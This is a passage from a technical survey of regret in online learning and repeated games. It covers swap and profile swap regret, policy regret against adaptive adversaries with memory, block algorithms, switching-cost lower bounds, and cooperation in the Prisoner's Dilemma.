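where $x_t\otimes y_t$ is the table of all products of an entry of $x_t$ with an entry of $y_t$. This table is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs. Profile swap regret describes $\varphi$ as a weighted average of products $x_{(k)}\otimes y_{(k)}$ with weights $\lambda_k$, which needn't correspond to actual rounds, and takes the description with the least regret:

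$$R_{\text{prof}}=T\cdot\min\sum_k\lambda_k\Bigl[\max_{x}u_L(x,y_{(k)})-u_L(x_{(k)},y_{(k)})\Bigr].$$

If this is zero, $\varphi$ is an average of pairs in which the learner best responds, so the opponent can't have earned more than $V$. If $\varphi$ is not such an average, a plane separates it from all such averages. The plane's coefficients define payoffs for an opponent that prefers $\varphi$ to anything it could get by committing to a fixed strategy.

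Computing the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. A learner can still keep this regret at order $\sqrt T$ with an efficient algorithm that steers $\varphi$ towards the set of safe tables. No learner can guarantee such a rate for swap regret over complete plans.

The characterization assumes that the learner sees the opponent's actions. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose only feedback is what each of its own plans would have earned is safe in every game if and only if it has no polytope swap regret.

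### A safe learner may still earn little

The Stackelberg cap limits what the opponent earns, but the learner may do poorly even when the cap holds. In Chicken, the Stackelberg value is 7, the payoff for daring while the other player yields. An opponent that always dares can earn nearly 7 per round against any learner with no external regret, because the learner soon yields and earns 2.

If a learner openly committed to daring in every round, an opponent that maximizes its own payoff would yield, since yielding earns the opponent 2 and crashing earns it 0. The learner would then earn 7 per round. But if the opponent dared anyway, the learner would earn 0 instead of the 2 it could get by yielding. Swap regret doesn't count the 5 per round that a yielding learner misses, because it holds the opponent's actions fixed, whereas policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have reacted.

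A no-swap-regret algorithm does give the learner a weaker guarantee about its own payoff. For every algorithm whose worst-case swap regret is proportional to $T$, there is some opponent against which a no-swap-regret algorithm earns strictly more. So no other algorithm does at least as well as a no-swap-regret algorithm against every opponent and better against some. But some algorithms with high swap regret also have this property, so a learner that knows something about its opponent may prefer one of them. Multiplicative weights lacks the property in some games.

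*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) looks for the algorithm that earns the learner the most when it knows the probabilities of several possible opponents, each of which will respond optimally to the algorithm. If the algorithm must have no external regret, the paper's method finds the best one in polynomial time. This algorithm in effect offers each type of opponent a pattern of play and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from it. Without the restriction, the learner may earn more, as in Chicken, but the paper's method takes exponential time when both the game and the number of possible opponents are large.

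## Policy regret and environments that react

Unlike the other three standards, policy regret accounts for how the environment would have reacted to each alternative. With losses again between 0 and 1, no learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. But if the environment's reactions depend only on the last few actions, a learner can achieve low policy regret by repeating each action for several rounds, although its regret per round then falls more slowly.

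### A comparison with events that could not have happened

Suppose someone decides every evening whether to rest or work late. Working late exhausts her, so the next day has loss 1 whichever she chooses that evening. The day after an evening of rest has loss 0.1 if she rests again and 0 if she works late. This environment has memory 1, because each day's loss depends only on that day's choice and the previous one. The table compares two habits over a year that begins after an evening of rest.

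| Habit | Total loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 36.5 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Always work late | 364 | 0 | 327.5 |

External regret makes working late, the worse habit, look better than resting. If she always rests, the comparator is a version of her who works late every evening and still wakes up rested every morning. If she always works late, the comparator is a version of her who rests all year and is exhausted anyway.

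Arora and colleagues criticize external regret because a learner can reduce it either by lowering its own loss or by raising the loss of the comparators. Suppose the environment responds to some action by giving every action loss 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps playing this action stops its regret from growing, because the alternatives also have loss 1, but it hasn't learned which actions are good.

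The criticism is older than the name "policy regret". De Farias and Megiddo objected in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (2003) that minimizing regret makes sense only if the environment's choices don't depend on the learner's. In their example, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, standard algorithms learn to defect against an opponent who would cooperate with a cooperative player. A year earlier, Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues had studied actions with long-term effects in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory* (2002). Their algorithm's excess loss over the best of finitely many experts is of order $T^{-1/3}$ per round, or $T^{2/3}$ in total. Arora and colleagues credit Merhav and colleagues and a later article by de Farias and Megiddo, *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (2006). Arora and colleagues contribute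 a general method that works under bandit feedback.

### No learner can guarantee low policy regret

The impossibility proof uses an adversary that sets losses based only on the learner's first action. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and let B be one that the learner plays first with probability at least 1/2. The adversary sets all losses in round 1 to 0. In every later round, both actions have loss 1 if the learner played B in round 1, and loss 0 if it played A.

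The learner's expected loss is at least $(T-1)/2$, whereas always playing A would have given a loss of 0. Its policy regret is therefore at least $(T-1)/2$, nearly half of the largest possible loss. Its external, internal and swap regret are all 0, because both actions have the same loss in every round. Full information doesn't help, because it only shows the learner the same loss for both actions, and the learner makes the only choice that matters before it observes anything useful.

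More actions make the problem worse. With $N$ actions, the adversary can pick the action that the learner is least likely to play first, and set the later losses to 0 only if the learner starts with it. The policy regret is then at least $(1-1/N)(T-1)$, which is about 0.9 per round for ten actions.

De Farias and Megiddo had used a similar trap in matching pennies. The learner wins a round if its coin differs from the opponent's. The opponent has a secret string of, say, 20 heads and tails. If the learner's first 20 choices match the string, the opponent shows tails forever after. Otherwise it plays at random. An expert who knows the string wins every round from the 21st on. If the opponent drew the string at random, a learner has about one chance in a million of matching it, and otherwise wins only half the time.

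An adversary can also cause high policy regret without a trap. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary that simulates Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, and gives each action a loss equal to the probability with which Exp3 would play it. Exp3 divides the observed loss by that probability, so it adds exactly 1 to the estimated total loss of whichever action it draws. It therefore keeps moving to actions it has played less. In every round, its expected loss is $\sum_i p_t(i)^2$, at least $1/N$.

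A player that always repeats one action does much better, because the simulated Exp3 gives that action less and less probability. With ten actions, a million rounds and the learning rate that minimizes Exp3's regret bound, Exp3 loses at least 100,000, while a player that repeats one action loses about 155.

### Holding each action for a block

An adversary with bounded memory cannot penalize the learner forever for an early action. If the adversary remembers only the last $m$ actions, then after playing $y$ for $m$ rounds, the learner faces exactly the losses it would have faced had it played $y$ from the start.

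Arora and colleagues use this to convert a standard algorithm into one with low policy regret. They divide the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau>m$. At the start of each block, the learner gets an action from the standard algorithm and plays it for the whole block. It then feeds the average loss over the block back to the algorithm as the loss for a single round. This requires only bandit feedback.

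Suppose the standard algorithm has external regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, even against an adaptive adversary. The policy regret of the block version then satisfies

$$R_{\text{pol}}\;\le\;\tau\,R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The terms have different causes:

- The standard algorithm sees about $T/\tau$ rounds, so its regret is at most $R(T/\tau)$ in block averages. Each block average stands for $\tau$ actual rounds, which multiplies the regret by $\tau$.
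- That regret still compares the learner with someone who switches to $y$ at the start of a block, after the learner's actual past. In the first $m$ rounds of the block, the adversary may still be reacting to that past, and the loss can differ by up to 1 per round from that of always playing $y$. This adds at most $m$ for each of the $T/\tau$ blocks. From round $m+1$ of the block onwards, the two losses are equal.
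- If $T$ isn't a multiple of $\tau$, fewer than $\tau$ rounds are left over at the end, and they add at most $\tau$.

Longer blocks reduce the regret from transitions but give the algorithm fewer observations. If $R(J)=\sqrt J$, the first term is $\tau\sqrt{T/\tau}=\sqrt{T\tau}$. The table shows the bound for a million rounds and $m=1$.

| Block length $\tau$ | $\sqrt{T\tau}$ | $Tm/\tau$ | Remainder $\tau$ | Total |
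|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 10 | 103,172 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33,623 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 110,100 |

With $\tau=100$, the policy regret is about 20,000, or 0.02 per round. In general, $\sqrt{T\tau}$ and $T/\tau$ both equal $T^{2/3}$ when $\tau=T^{1/3}$, so square-root regret for the standard algorithm becomes policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. By the same calculation, regret of order $J^q$ becomes policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For example, regret of order $J^{3/4}$ for a bandit algorithm with convex losses becomes policy regret of order $T^{4/5}$.

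These figures are for all constants equal to 1. The bound that Arora and colleagues use for Exp3 has the leading term $(m+1)(7N\ln N)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For ten actions, a million rounds and $m=1$, this is about 109,000, or 0.11 per round.

The learner doesn't need to know $m$ if its blocks are longer than $m$, but knowing it helps. With unit constants and $m=50$, blocks of 100 rounds give a useless bound of 510,000, while blocks of about 2,150 rounds reduce it to 72,000. If the learner adjusts the block length to $m$, the regret grows as $m^{1/3}$ instead of $m$. A learner that knows $m$ can also leave the first $m$ rounds of each block out of the average. The averages then no longer depend on earlier blocks, so a standard algorithm with a guarantee against oblivious adversaries is enough.

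The comparator can also be a sequence that changes action up to $s$ times, provided the standard algorithm has low regret against such sequences. Each change affects at most one block, which adds $s\tau$ to the bound. With blocks of 100 rounds, ten changes add 1,000.

### Replacement rules with replayed reactions

The block method also works for internal and swap regret. The learner runs an algorithm for that kind of regret on the block averages, and the same bound holds with $R$ as that algorithm's regret guarantee. A replacement rule turns a block of one action into a block of another. After the first $m$ rounds of the block, an adversary with memory $m$ remembers only the replacement action, so it reacts the same way whether or not the rule also changed earlier blocks.

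Under bandit feedback, a swap-regret bound of order $N\sqrt J$ gives swap policy regret of order $N^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ for a fixed $m$. The blocks must be shorter than for external regret, about $T^{1/3}/N^{2/3}$ rounds, because the algorithm needs more observations. With ten actions and a million rounds, each block lasts about 22 rounds and the regret is about 46,000, ignoring constants.

Internal and swap policy regret recompute the environment's reactions to the replaced actions but hold the learner's own draws fixed. If a client had applied a replacement rule to the algorithm's advice from the start, the algorithm would have observed different losses and given different advice. Swap policy regret doesn't include this effect. This doesn't matter for constant comparators, since they don't depend on the advice.

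### Why learning is slower when past actions matter

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better method could achieve $\sqrt T$. A year later, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the answer depends on the type of adversary and on the feedback. The best possible rates below include a result from *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) and ignore logarithms and the number of actions.

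| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious with switching costs | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory 1 | Between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Fixed memory of 2 or more | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unbounded memory | $T$ | $T$ |

The lower bound for switching costs under bandit feedback uses two actions whose losses move together. The loss of action 1 follows a random walk with steps of standard deviation 1, and action 2 has the same loss plus or minus a fixed gap of $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, which looks the same whichever action is better. It gets information about which is better only when it switches, because the change in loss then includes the gap.

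With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01. The noise is a hundred times as large, so the learner needs about $100^2=10{,}000$ switches to detect the gap. If each switch adds 1 to the loss, that is 10,000 in total. A learner that switches much less often can't identify the better action, so it plays the worse one about half the time and loses about 5,000. Both amounts are of order $T^{2/3}$.

However, this walk typically drifts about 1,000 from its starting point in a million rounds, while losses should stay between 0 and 1. Independent noise in each round would stay within these bounds, but the learner could then play each action for a long stretch and compare their average losses, switching only once.

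Dekel and colleagues solve this with a random walk on several time scales. The noise in each round is the noise of an earlier round plus a new random term. They find the earlier round by writing the round number in binary and changing its last 1 to 0. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so it inherits its noise from round 176, which is 10110000. Round 176 inherits from 160, and 160 from 128. The noise in round 180 is therefore a sum of four terms. In a million rounds, no sum has more than 20 terms, which keeps the losses within bounds with high probability. For any switch, at most 20 of the later rounds inherit directly from a round before it, so the switch reveals little.

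Dekel and colleagues prove a lower bound of $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2T)$ on regret, including switching costs. For two actions and a million rounds, the bound is only about 6, so it is useful for understanding how regret grows but not for estimating regret in a game of that length. If each switch costs $c$, the rate is multiplied by $c^{1/3}$. They also prove that any bandit algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$ when there are no switching costs, such as Exp3, can be made to switch in nearly a constant fraction of the rounds.

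Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, determines the rate up to constant factors. When $T$ is much larger than $N$, it is

$$\frac{N^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/N)}.$$

Playing one action throughout each block is therefore slightly worse than optimal. Gan's algorithm makes up to four switches at random times within a block and gives more weight to losses observed near a switch. For two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6.

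These lower bounds require dependence between rounds. If the losses in different rounds are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieves regret only slightly above $\sqrt T$ with very few switches. The learner plays each remaining action for one long stretch per stage, then discards those that did clearly worse. The stages grow so quickly that five are enough for a million rounds, so a learner with two actions switches at most ten times.

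**Switching costs under full information.** The learner can see both losses without switching, so it only has to avoid unnecessary changes. Dekel and colleagues credit Sascha Geulen and coauthors with one method, the shrinking dartboard. The learner updates the weights of Hedge as usual. After playing action $i$, it keeps that action with probability $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$ and otherwise draws a new one from $p_{t+1}$. Its action in each round still has the distribution that Hedge prescribes, but it draws a new action at most $\eta T$ times on average. The regret plus the switching costs is then at most

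$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}+\eta T,$$

which is $\sqrt{4.5\,T\ln N}$ for the best $\eta$. With two actions and a million rounds, that is about 1,770.

**General memory under full information.** Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that few switches are no longer enough in this setting. Their adversary gives all actions the same loss in each round, equal to the loss plus switching cost that the learner would have incurred in the previous round of the bandit game. It needs memory 2, because the previous round's switching cost depends on the action before it. Since all the losses are equal, seeing them tells the learner no more than bandit feedback would, and the lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ carries over. The original proof uses the drifting random walk. Applying the same delay to the losses of Dekel and colleagues, scaled down to fit between 0 and 1, extends the result to bounded losses,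 up to a logarithmic factor. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left the rate for memory 1 open.

This difficulty arises because, even with "full information", the learner sees only what each current action would have lost after the learner's actual past, not after a different one. If it could see $f_t(y,\dots,y)$ for every $y$, it could run the shrinking dartboard on these losses. Each switch would then affect at most $m$ rounds, so $m\eta T$ would replace $\eta T$ in the bound. The policy regret would be of order $\sqrt{mT\ln N}$, or about 2,430 for $m=2$, two actions and a million rounds.

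*Online Learning for Loss Functions with Memory and Applications to Statistical Arbitrage* (2013) also achieves $\sqrt T$ regret for losses with memory, under suitable conditions. *Online Learning for Adversaries with Memory* (Anava, Hazan and Mannor, 2015) obtains optimal rates for convex losses that change gradually with the learner's action. Gradual change helps because a learner that moves in small steps has recently played almost the same point, so its loss is close to what it would have been if it had always played its current point.

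**Reactive adversaries with switching costs.** Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, point out that an adaptive adversary can force regret proportional to $T$ once switching has a cost. Suppose there are two actions and each switch adds 1 to the learner's loss. From round 2 on, the adversary gives loss 1 to the action the learner played in the previous round and loss 0 to the other. The learner then loses 1 per round whether it stays or switches. On the losses that occurred, some constant action would have lost at most half as much, so the external regret is at least $(T-1)/2$. But actually playing a constant action would also have lost 1 per round, because the adversary would have reacted to it, so the policy regret is 0.

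### Recovery instead of bounded memory

In many environments, the effects of an action never fully disappear, but the learner can still make up for them. De Farias and Megiddo call an opponent flexible if following an expert for long enough leads to the same average result whatever happened before. The effect of the past on the average over $s$ rounds must shrink at least as fast as $s^{-\tau}$ for some $\tau>1/4$.

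Their algorithm picks an expert at the start of each phase and follows it until the phase ends. The first phase with a given expert lasts one round, the second lasts two, and so on, so after 100 selections the algorithm has followed that expert for 5,050 rounds. It usually picks the expert with the best record, counting only results from rounds in which it followed that expert. In the $i$-th phase, it instead picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$. Against a flexible opponent, its average result is in the long run at least as good as that of the best expert.

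Flexibility permits unlimited memory but requires each expert to have a stable long-run average, which the block method does not require. An oblivious adversary whose losses keep changing has no memory, but it need not be flexible.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, require only that the best result remain possible. They state their results for rewards, but the idea is the same for losses. Suppose one person takes $k$ arbitrary actions and then learns exactly how the environment works, while another has acted optimally from the start. An environment is value-stable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the first person can keep their extra loss over the next $n$ rounds to at most $d(k)+\varepsilon n$, where $d(k)$ grows more slowly than $k$. This bound may fail, but only with a probability that shrinks quickly with $n$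 and doesn't depend on the past.

The adversary that simulates Exp3 has this property, even though its losses depend on the entire history. In the example with ten actions, the learner can at any time switch to the action with the lowest current loss and stay with it. That action's loss is at most 0.1 and keeps falling, so the learner's total loss from then on is at most about 155. Ryabko and Hutter prove that value-stability also holds for every finite-state Markov decision process in which some policy visits every state infinitely often.

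Their main theorem concerns a learner with a countable list of value-stable environments that includes the true one. They construct a policy whose long-run average reward is optimal in every environment on the list. The learner acts on its current hypothesis and occasionally tests another under which it could get a better result. It discards any hypothesis that conflicts with its observations. The tests don't affect the long-run average because the learner loses little reward while recovering from them.

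An example with two actions, *a* and *b*, shows that slow recovery isn't enough. Action *a* always has loss 0.5. In the basic environment, *b* always has loss 1. For each whole number $s$ there is another environment, where *b* has loss 0 once the learner has played *a* at least $s$ times and has played *b* more times in a row than it has played *a* in total. In all of these environments, a learner that has taken $k$ actions can recover with a loss proportional to $k$.

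To rule out every such environment, the learner must repeatedly play *b* for longer than it has played *a* so far. In the basic environment, its average loss is then at least 0.75 at the end of each of these runs, although always playing *a* would have given 0.5. If it eventually stops these runs, it misses the chance of zero loss in some environment with a large $s$. So no policy is optimal in all of these environments.

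Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if it allows recovery but sets no limit on how long recovery takes. For such environments, they can guarantee only that the learner's average comes arbitrarily close to the optimum infinitely often, and it may be much worse in between. For example, suppose the learner stands on a line where staying at position 0 has a loss of 0 and every other action has a loss of 1. After 1,000 steps away from 0, the learner needs 1,000 steps to get back. If it could return in a single step from anywhere, the environment would be value-stable.

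For environments with irreversible mistakes, Ryabko and Hutter replace the optimum with the best average loss still achievable after the worst possible beginning. In the two-action trap from the impossibility proof, opening with B leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, so the standard is an average loss of 1, which any learner meets.

Arora and colleagues compare this approach with their own. Bounded memory and fast recovery both limit the effect of early mistakes. Ryabko and Hutter's learner competes with the optimal policy for the environment, which is much more demanding than competing with constant actions. But its algorithm is computationally intractable, and its guarantee doesn't cover any finite number of rounds. It also requires the true environment to be on the learner's list, and the list can't include every environment. Even if actions don't affect the environment, so that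 recovery is immediate, no policy can predict every sequence of zeros and ones. For each deterministic policy, some sequence makes every prediction wrong. The block method needs no list, and its bound holds for every $T$.

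## Policy regret in repeated games

Unlike external regret, policy regret takes the environment's reactions into account. This doesn't make it a stricter standard, because in some environments a learner can keep either kind of regret low but not both. In a game, whether this conflict arises depends on how quickly the other players react.

### An environment that forces a choice

In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove that the conflict occurs against an adversary with fixed memory. In the simplest case, the learner has two actions to choose from, and the losses depend on its last two choices.

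| Last two actions | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Anything else | 1 | 1 |

After two rounds of A, the learner can play B with no loss, but it must then play A twice at a loss of 1 before it can do so again. The next table excludes the first two rounds.

| Play | Total loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | $T/2$ | $T/2$ | 0 |
| A, A, B repeated | $2T/3$ | 0 | $T/6$ |

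No other way of playing avoids the conflict. Let $x$ be the number of rounds in which the learner plays A after two As, and $y$ the number in which it plays B after two As. Its total loss is $T-x/2-y$. On the losses that occurred, always playing B would have lost $T-x-y$, so the external regret is $x/2$. Always playing A from the start would have lost $T/2$, so the policy regret is $T/2-x/2-y$. Each free round requires two expensive ones, which means that $3y\le T-x$. The policy regret is therefore at least $(T-x)/6$, and

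$$6R_{\text{pol}}+2R_{\text{ext}}\ge T.$$

At least one of external regret and policy regret must be $T/8$ or more. Hedge's guarantee covers adaptive adversaries, so over 10,000 rounds its external regret here is at most 59, and its policy regret is at least about 1,650. A learner that repeats each action for a block of rounds has low policy regret, so its external regret is close to $T/2$ or higher. That learner also has a lower total loss than Hedge. External regret includes the zero-loss round that B would bring but omits the two high-loss rounds that follow.

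Arora and colleagues claim that any play with low external regret has a policy regret of about $T/2$, but it can be as low as $T/6$, as in the cycle A, A, B. They also describe a symmetric variant, in which an action has a loss of 0.5 if it repeats the previous two actions, 0 if those two were equal and it differs from them, and 1 if those two were unequal. This variant doesn't produce the conflict between low external regret and low policy regret. The cycle A, A, B, B has a total loss of $T/2$, so its policy regret is 0 and its external regret is $-T/8$.

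### Opponents who react slowly

An adversary in a game usually pursues its own interests rather than trying to cause regret. Arora and colleagues show that if two players use stable algorithms with no external regret, both also have low policy regret.

An algorithm is stable if the other player's most recent actions have little influence on what it does next. Let $q_t$ be the distribution that the opponent plays in round $t$, and $q_t'$ the distribution it would have played if the learner's last $m$ actions had been different. The opponent's algorithm is stable if the sum of the distances between $q_t$ and $q_t'$ over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$. For Hedge and Exp3, this sum is of order $m\sqrt T$.

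The proof splits policy regret into two parts. One is the external regret, which compares the learner with a fixed action while the opponent keeps playing $q_t$. The other is the change in that action's loss when the opponent plays $q_t'$ instead. For losses between 0 and 1, this change is at most half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, so

$$R_{\text{pol}}\le R_{\text{ext}}+\frac12\sum_t\|q_t'-q_t\|_1.$$

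If the opponent uses Hedge with learning rate $\eta$, changing the losses it saw in one round shifts at most $\eta/2$ of its probability. Changing the losses in $m$ rounds shifts at most $m\eta/2$, which adds up to $m\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ over the game for the usual $\eta$. With two actions each and 10,000 rounds, the policy regret is then at most 177 for $m=1$ and 1,236 for $m=10$. For $m=100$, the bound exceeds 10,000, so it is useless.

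The theorem follows mostly from its assumption. If the opponent hardly reacts to the last $m$ actions, replaying its reactions to them can't change much, so policy regret is almost the same as external regret. The definition also replays only those $m$ actions, even if the opponent remembers the whole game. This matches the original definition of policy regret when the opponent's memory is at most $m$, but a Hedge player's memory is unbounded.

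The difference is large in Chicken. Suppose two Hedge players have settled into a pattern in which the column player dares and the row player yields, which gives the row player a payoff of 2 per round. If the row player had dared in the last ten rounds, the column player would still be daring, so by the 2018 definition the row player has no policy regret. But if the row player had dared from the start, the column player would have learned to yield early on, and the row player would have earned nearly 7 per round.

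### Policy equilibrium

Arora and colleagues also define a counterpart of coarse correlated equilibrium for players with no policy regret. It is a distribution over reaction rules instead of actions, because it has to specify both what the players do and how each would react if the other deviated.

With memory 1, a reaction rule $f$ for player 1 gives an action for each possible last action of player 2, and a rule $g$ for player 2 does the same in reverse. Let $\pi$ be a joint distribution over pairs $(f,g)$. If the players draw a new pair every round, they move from the actions $(a,b)$ to $(f(b),g(a))$. This random process has at least one stationary distribution $\sigma$, which describes long-run play. If player 1 instead always played $a'$, player 2 would respond with $g(a')$. The distribution $\pi$ is a policy equilibrium if, for some stationary $\sigma$ and every action $a'$,

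$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\sigma}\,u_1(a,b)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{(f,g)\sim\pi}\,u_1(a',g(a')),$$

and the same holds for player 2 with the same $\sigma$. If both players have no policy regret, their play approaches the set of distributions that policy equilibria generate.

Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium. Let $\pi$ draw a pair of actions from the coarse correlated equilibrium and give each player the rule that plays its action whatever happened before. Nobody reacts to a deviation, so the conditions for the two equilibria are identical. Arora and colleagues prove it differently, using players who follow a script and switch to Exp3 if the frequencies of play are wrong. To keep the algorithms stable, the players wait for a further block of $\sqrt T$ rounds before switching, so the last few actions can't affect their current play.

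The converse fails in a game where the column player earns 1 whatever happens, and the row player earns the following.

| Row's action | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the column player chooses Left after A and Right after B, and the row player always chooses A. The row player earns 0.75 per round and would have earned almost nothing by always playing B, so this is a policy equilibrium. It isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium, because B earns 1 against Left. A count like the one for the first example shows that the row player's external and policy regret against this column player always add up to at least $T/4$.

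The column player in this game has no regret of any kind, since all its payoffs are equal. So for the two standards to be compatible, the opponent must be stable as well as have no external regret. This column player isn't stable, because it changes its action completely in response to a single move.

### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Such reactions can sustain cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

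| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting earns a player 0.4 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 0.2 more if the other player defects. A player that cooperates in $n$ rounds therefore has external regret of at least $0.2n$. If both players have no external regret, they must both defect in almost every round, earning 0.2 each in those rounds.

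If both instead play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, they cooperate throughout and each earn 0.6 per round. Each has external regret of $0.4T$, because external regret is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating with a defector. Against tit-for-tat, a player that defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 1 and then 0, less than the 1.2 it would have earned by cooperating twice. Defecting raises a player's total only in the last round, by 0.4. Mutual tit-for-tat is also a policy equilibrium, since always defecting against it earns 0.2 per round in the long run.

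Policy regret with constant comparators is enough to justify tit-for-tat, but it does not count gains from switching between actions. Suppose the opponent defects only after two defections in a row. Always cooperating earns 0.6 per round and always defecting about 0.2, so a player that always cooperates has no policy regret. But alternating between defection and cooperation would earn 0.8.

Liu and colleagues therefore allow comparators that react to the history and change over time. Let $J(\pi,\rho)$ be player 1's total expected payoff when it uses the strategies $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T)$ and the others use $\rho=(\rho_1,\dots,\rho_T)$. Each $\pi_t$ and $\rho_t$ assigns probabilities to actions for every possible history. Repeated policy regret is

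$$R_{\text{rep}}=\max_{\hat\pi\in\mathcal C}J(\hat\pi,\rho)-J(\pi,\rho),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of allowed comparators. The opponents' actions change when the comparator creates a different history, but their strategies $\rho_t$ stay the same. If an opponent revises its strategy as it learns, the comparison leaves out how those revisions would have changed.

Low repeated policy regret permits cooperation but doesn't ensure it. Two players who always defect also have no repeated policy regret, because defecting is the best response to an opponent who always defects.

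### When repeated policy regret must be linear

Three counterexamples show why the strategies need restrictions. In the first two, the learner guesses the side of a coin, and the opponent always picks the side the learner guesses with probability at most 1/2.

- A comparator that can change its strategy every round guesses every coin correctly, while the learner is right at most half the time. The total change in the comparator's strategy must therefore grow more slowly than $T$.
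- A comparator with perfect memory can do the same with a strategy that never changes. It reads the round number from the length of the history and has a fixed guess for each round.
- An opponent with perfect memory can make the learner's first action decisive. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent first announces whether it will copy the learner's opening action or do the opposite, and it then repeats the resulting action forever. It picks whichever announcement makes permanent defection at least as likely as cooperation. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner earns at most 0.625 per round on average, and the comparator earns at least 0.75.

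The opponent in the last example needs to remember only one round, because it can store the outcome of the opening in its own actions. The block method from the previous section doesn't help here, because the learner's first action affects its payoffs forever.

Liu and colleagues rule out such opponents by requiring memory to decay exponentially. If two histories agree on their last $L$ rounds, an action's probability after one must be at least $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ times its probability after the other, for some constant $\gamma<1$. The case $L=0$ also limits how strongly a player can react to the most recent round. Tit-for-tat violates the condition for every $\gamma$, because its probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 0 after a single defection.

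Earlier work had found similar obstacles. In 2005, Martin Zinkevich proposed response regret, which considers strategies that depend on the whole history. Liu and colleagues explain that allowing such strategies makes the optimization problem convex, but the learner must store a number of probabilities that grows exponentially with the length of the game. With two players and two actions each, there are about $10^{12}$ possible histories after 20 rounds.

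They also cite Karl Schlag and Andriy Zapechelnyuk, who showed in 2012 that achieving no regret is impossible when the other players respond and the learner can't observe their full strategies. The result presumably concerns regret that includes those responses, since Hedge has no external regret against any adaptive opponent.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. To avoid this impossibility, they discuss assumptions under which a partner adapts only in ways that are rational for it. The regret they measure is the same as repeated policy regret without limits on memory.

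### Three algorithms and the Stag Hunt

Even with these restrictions, repeated policy regret is hard to minimize. The probability of a history is a product of the strategies used at each step, so the total payoff isn't a concave function of the learner's strategies. Liu and colleagues propose three methods.

The first assumes access to a subroutine that solves such optimization problems. It requires slowly changing comparators and decaying memory for every player, but the subroutine may be computationally intractable.

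The second minimizes a simpler quantity, local repeated policy regret, which adds up what the player would have gained by deviating in each single round and otherwise keeping to its strategy. Because only one round's strategy changes at a time, the problem becomes linear, and the learner can improve its strategy by gradient steps. If $P$ is the comparator's total change and $K$ the number of joint actions, the local regret per round of $n$ players who track $m$ past rounds is at most of order

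$$K^{m+1}\sqrt{P/T}+\bigl((2n+1)\gamma\bigr)^{m+1},$$

up to factors polynomial in $m$ and logarithmic in $T$. The theorem requires $\gamma\le1/(2n+4)$, which is 1/8 for two players. With two actions each, $\gamma=1/8$ and $m=4$, the second term is about 0.1, and reducing the first to 0.1 takes about $10^8P$ rounds, ignoring constants.

Liu and colleagues criticize the 2018 theorem because stable opponents hardly react to recent play, but their own second method has a similar limitation. With $\gamma=1/8$ and two actions, an opponent's probability of cooperating can vary by at most 1/15 between any two histories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff in the current round by at least 0.2. Raising the opponent's probability of cooperating in the next round by 1/15 adds only about 0.05, and later effects are smaller. Defecting is therefore better against any opponent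 that satisfies the method's condition.

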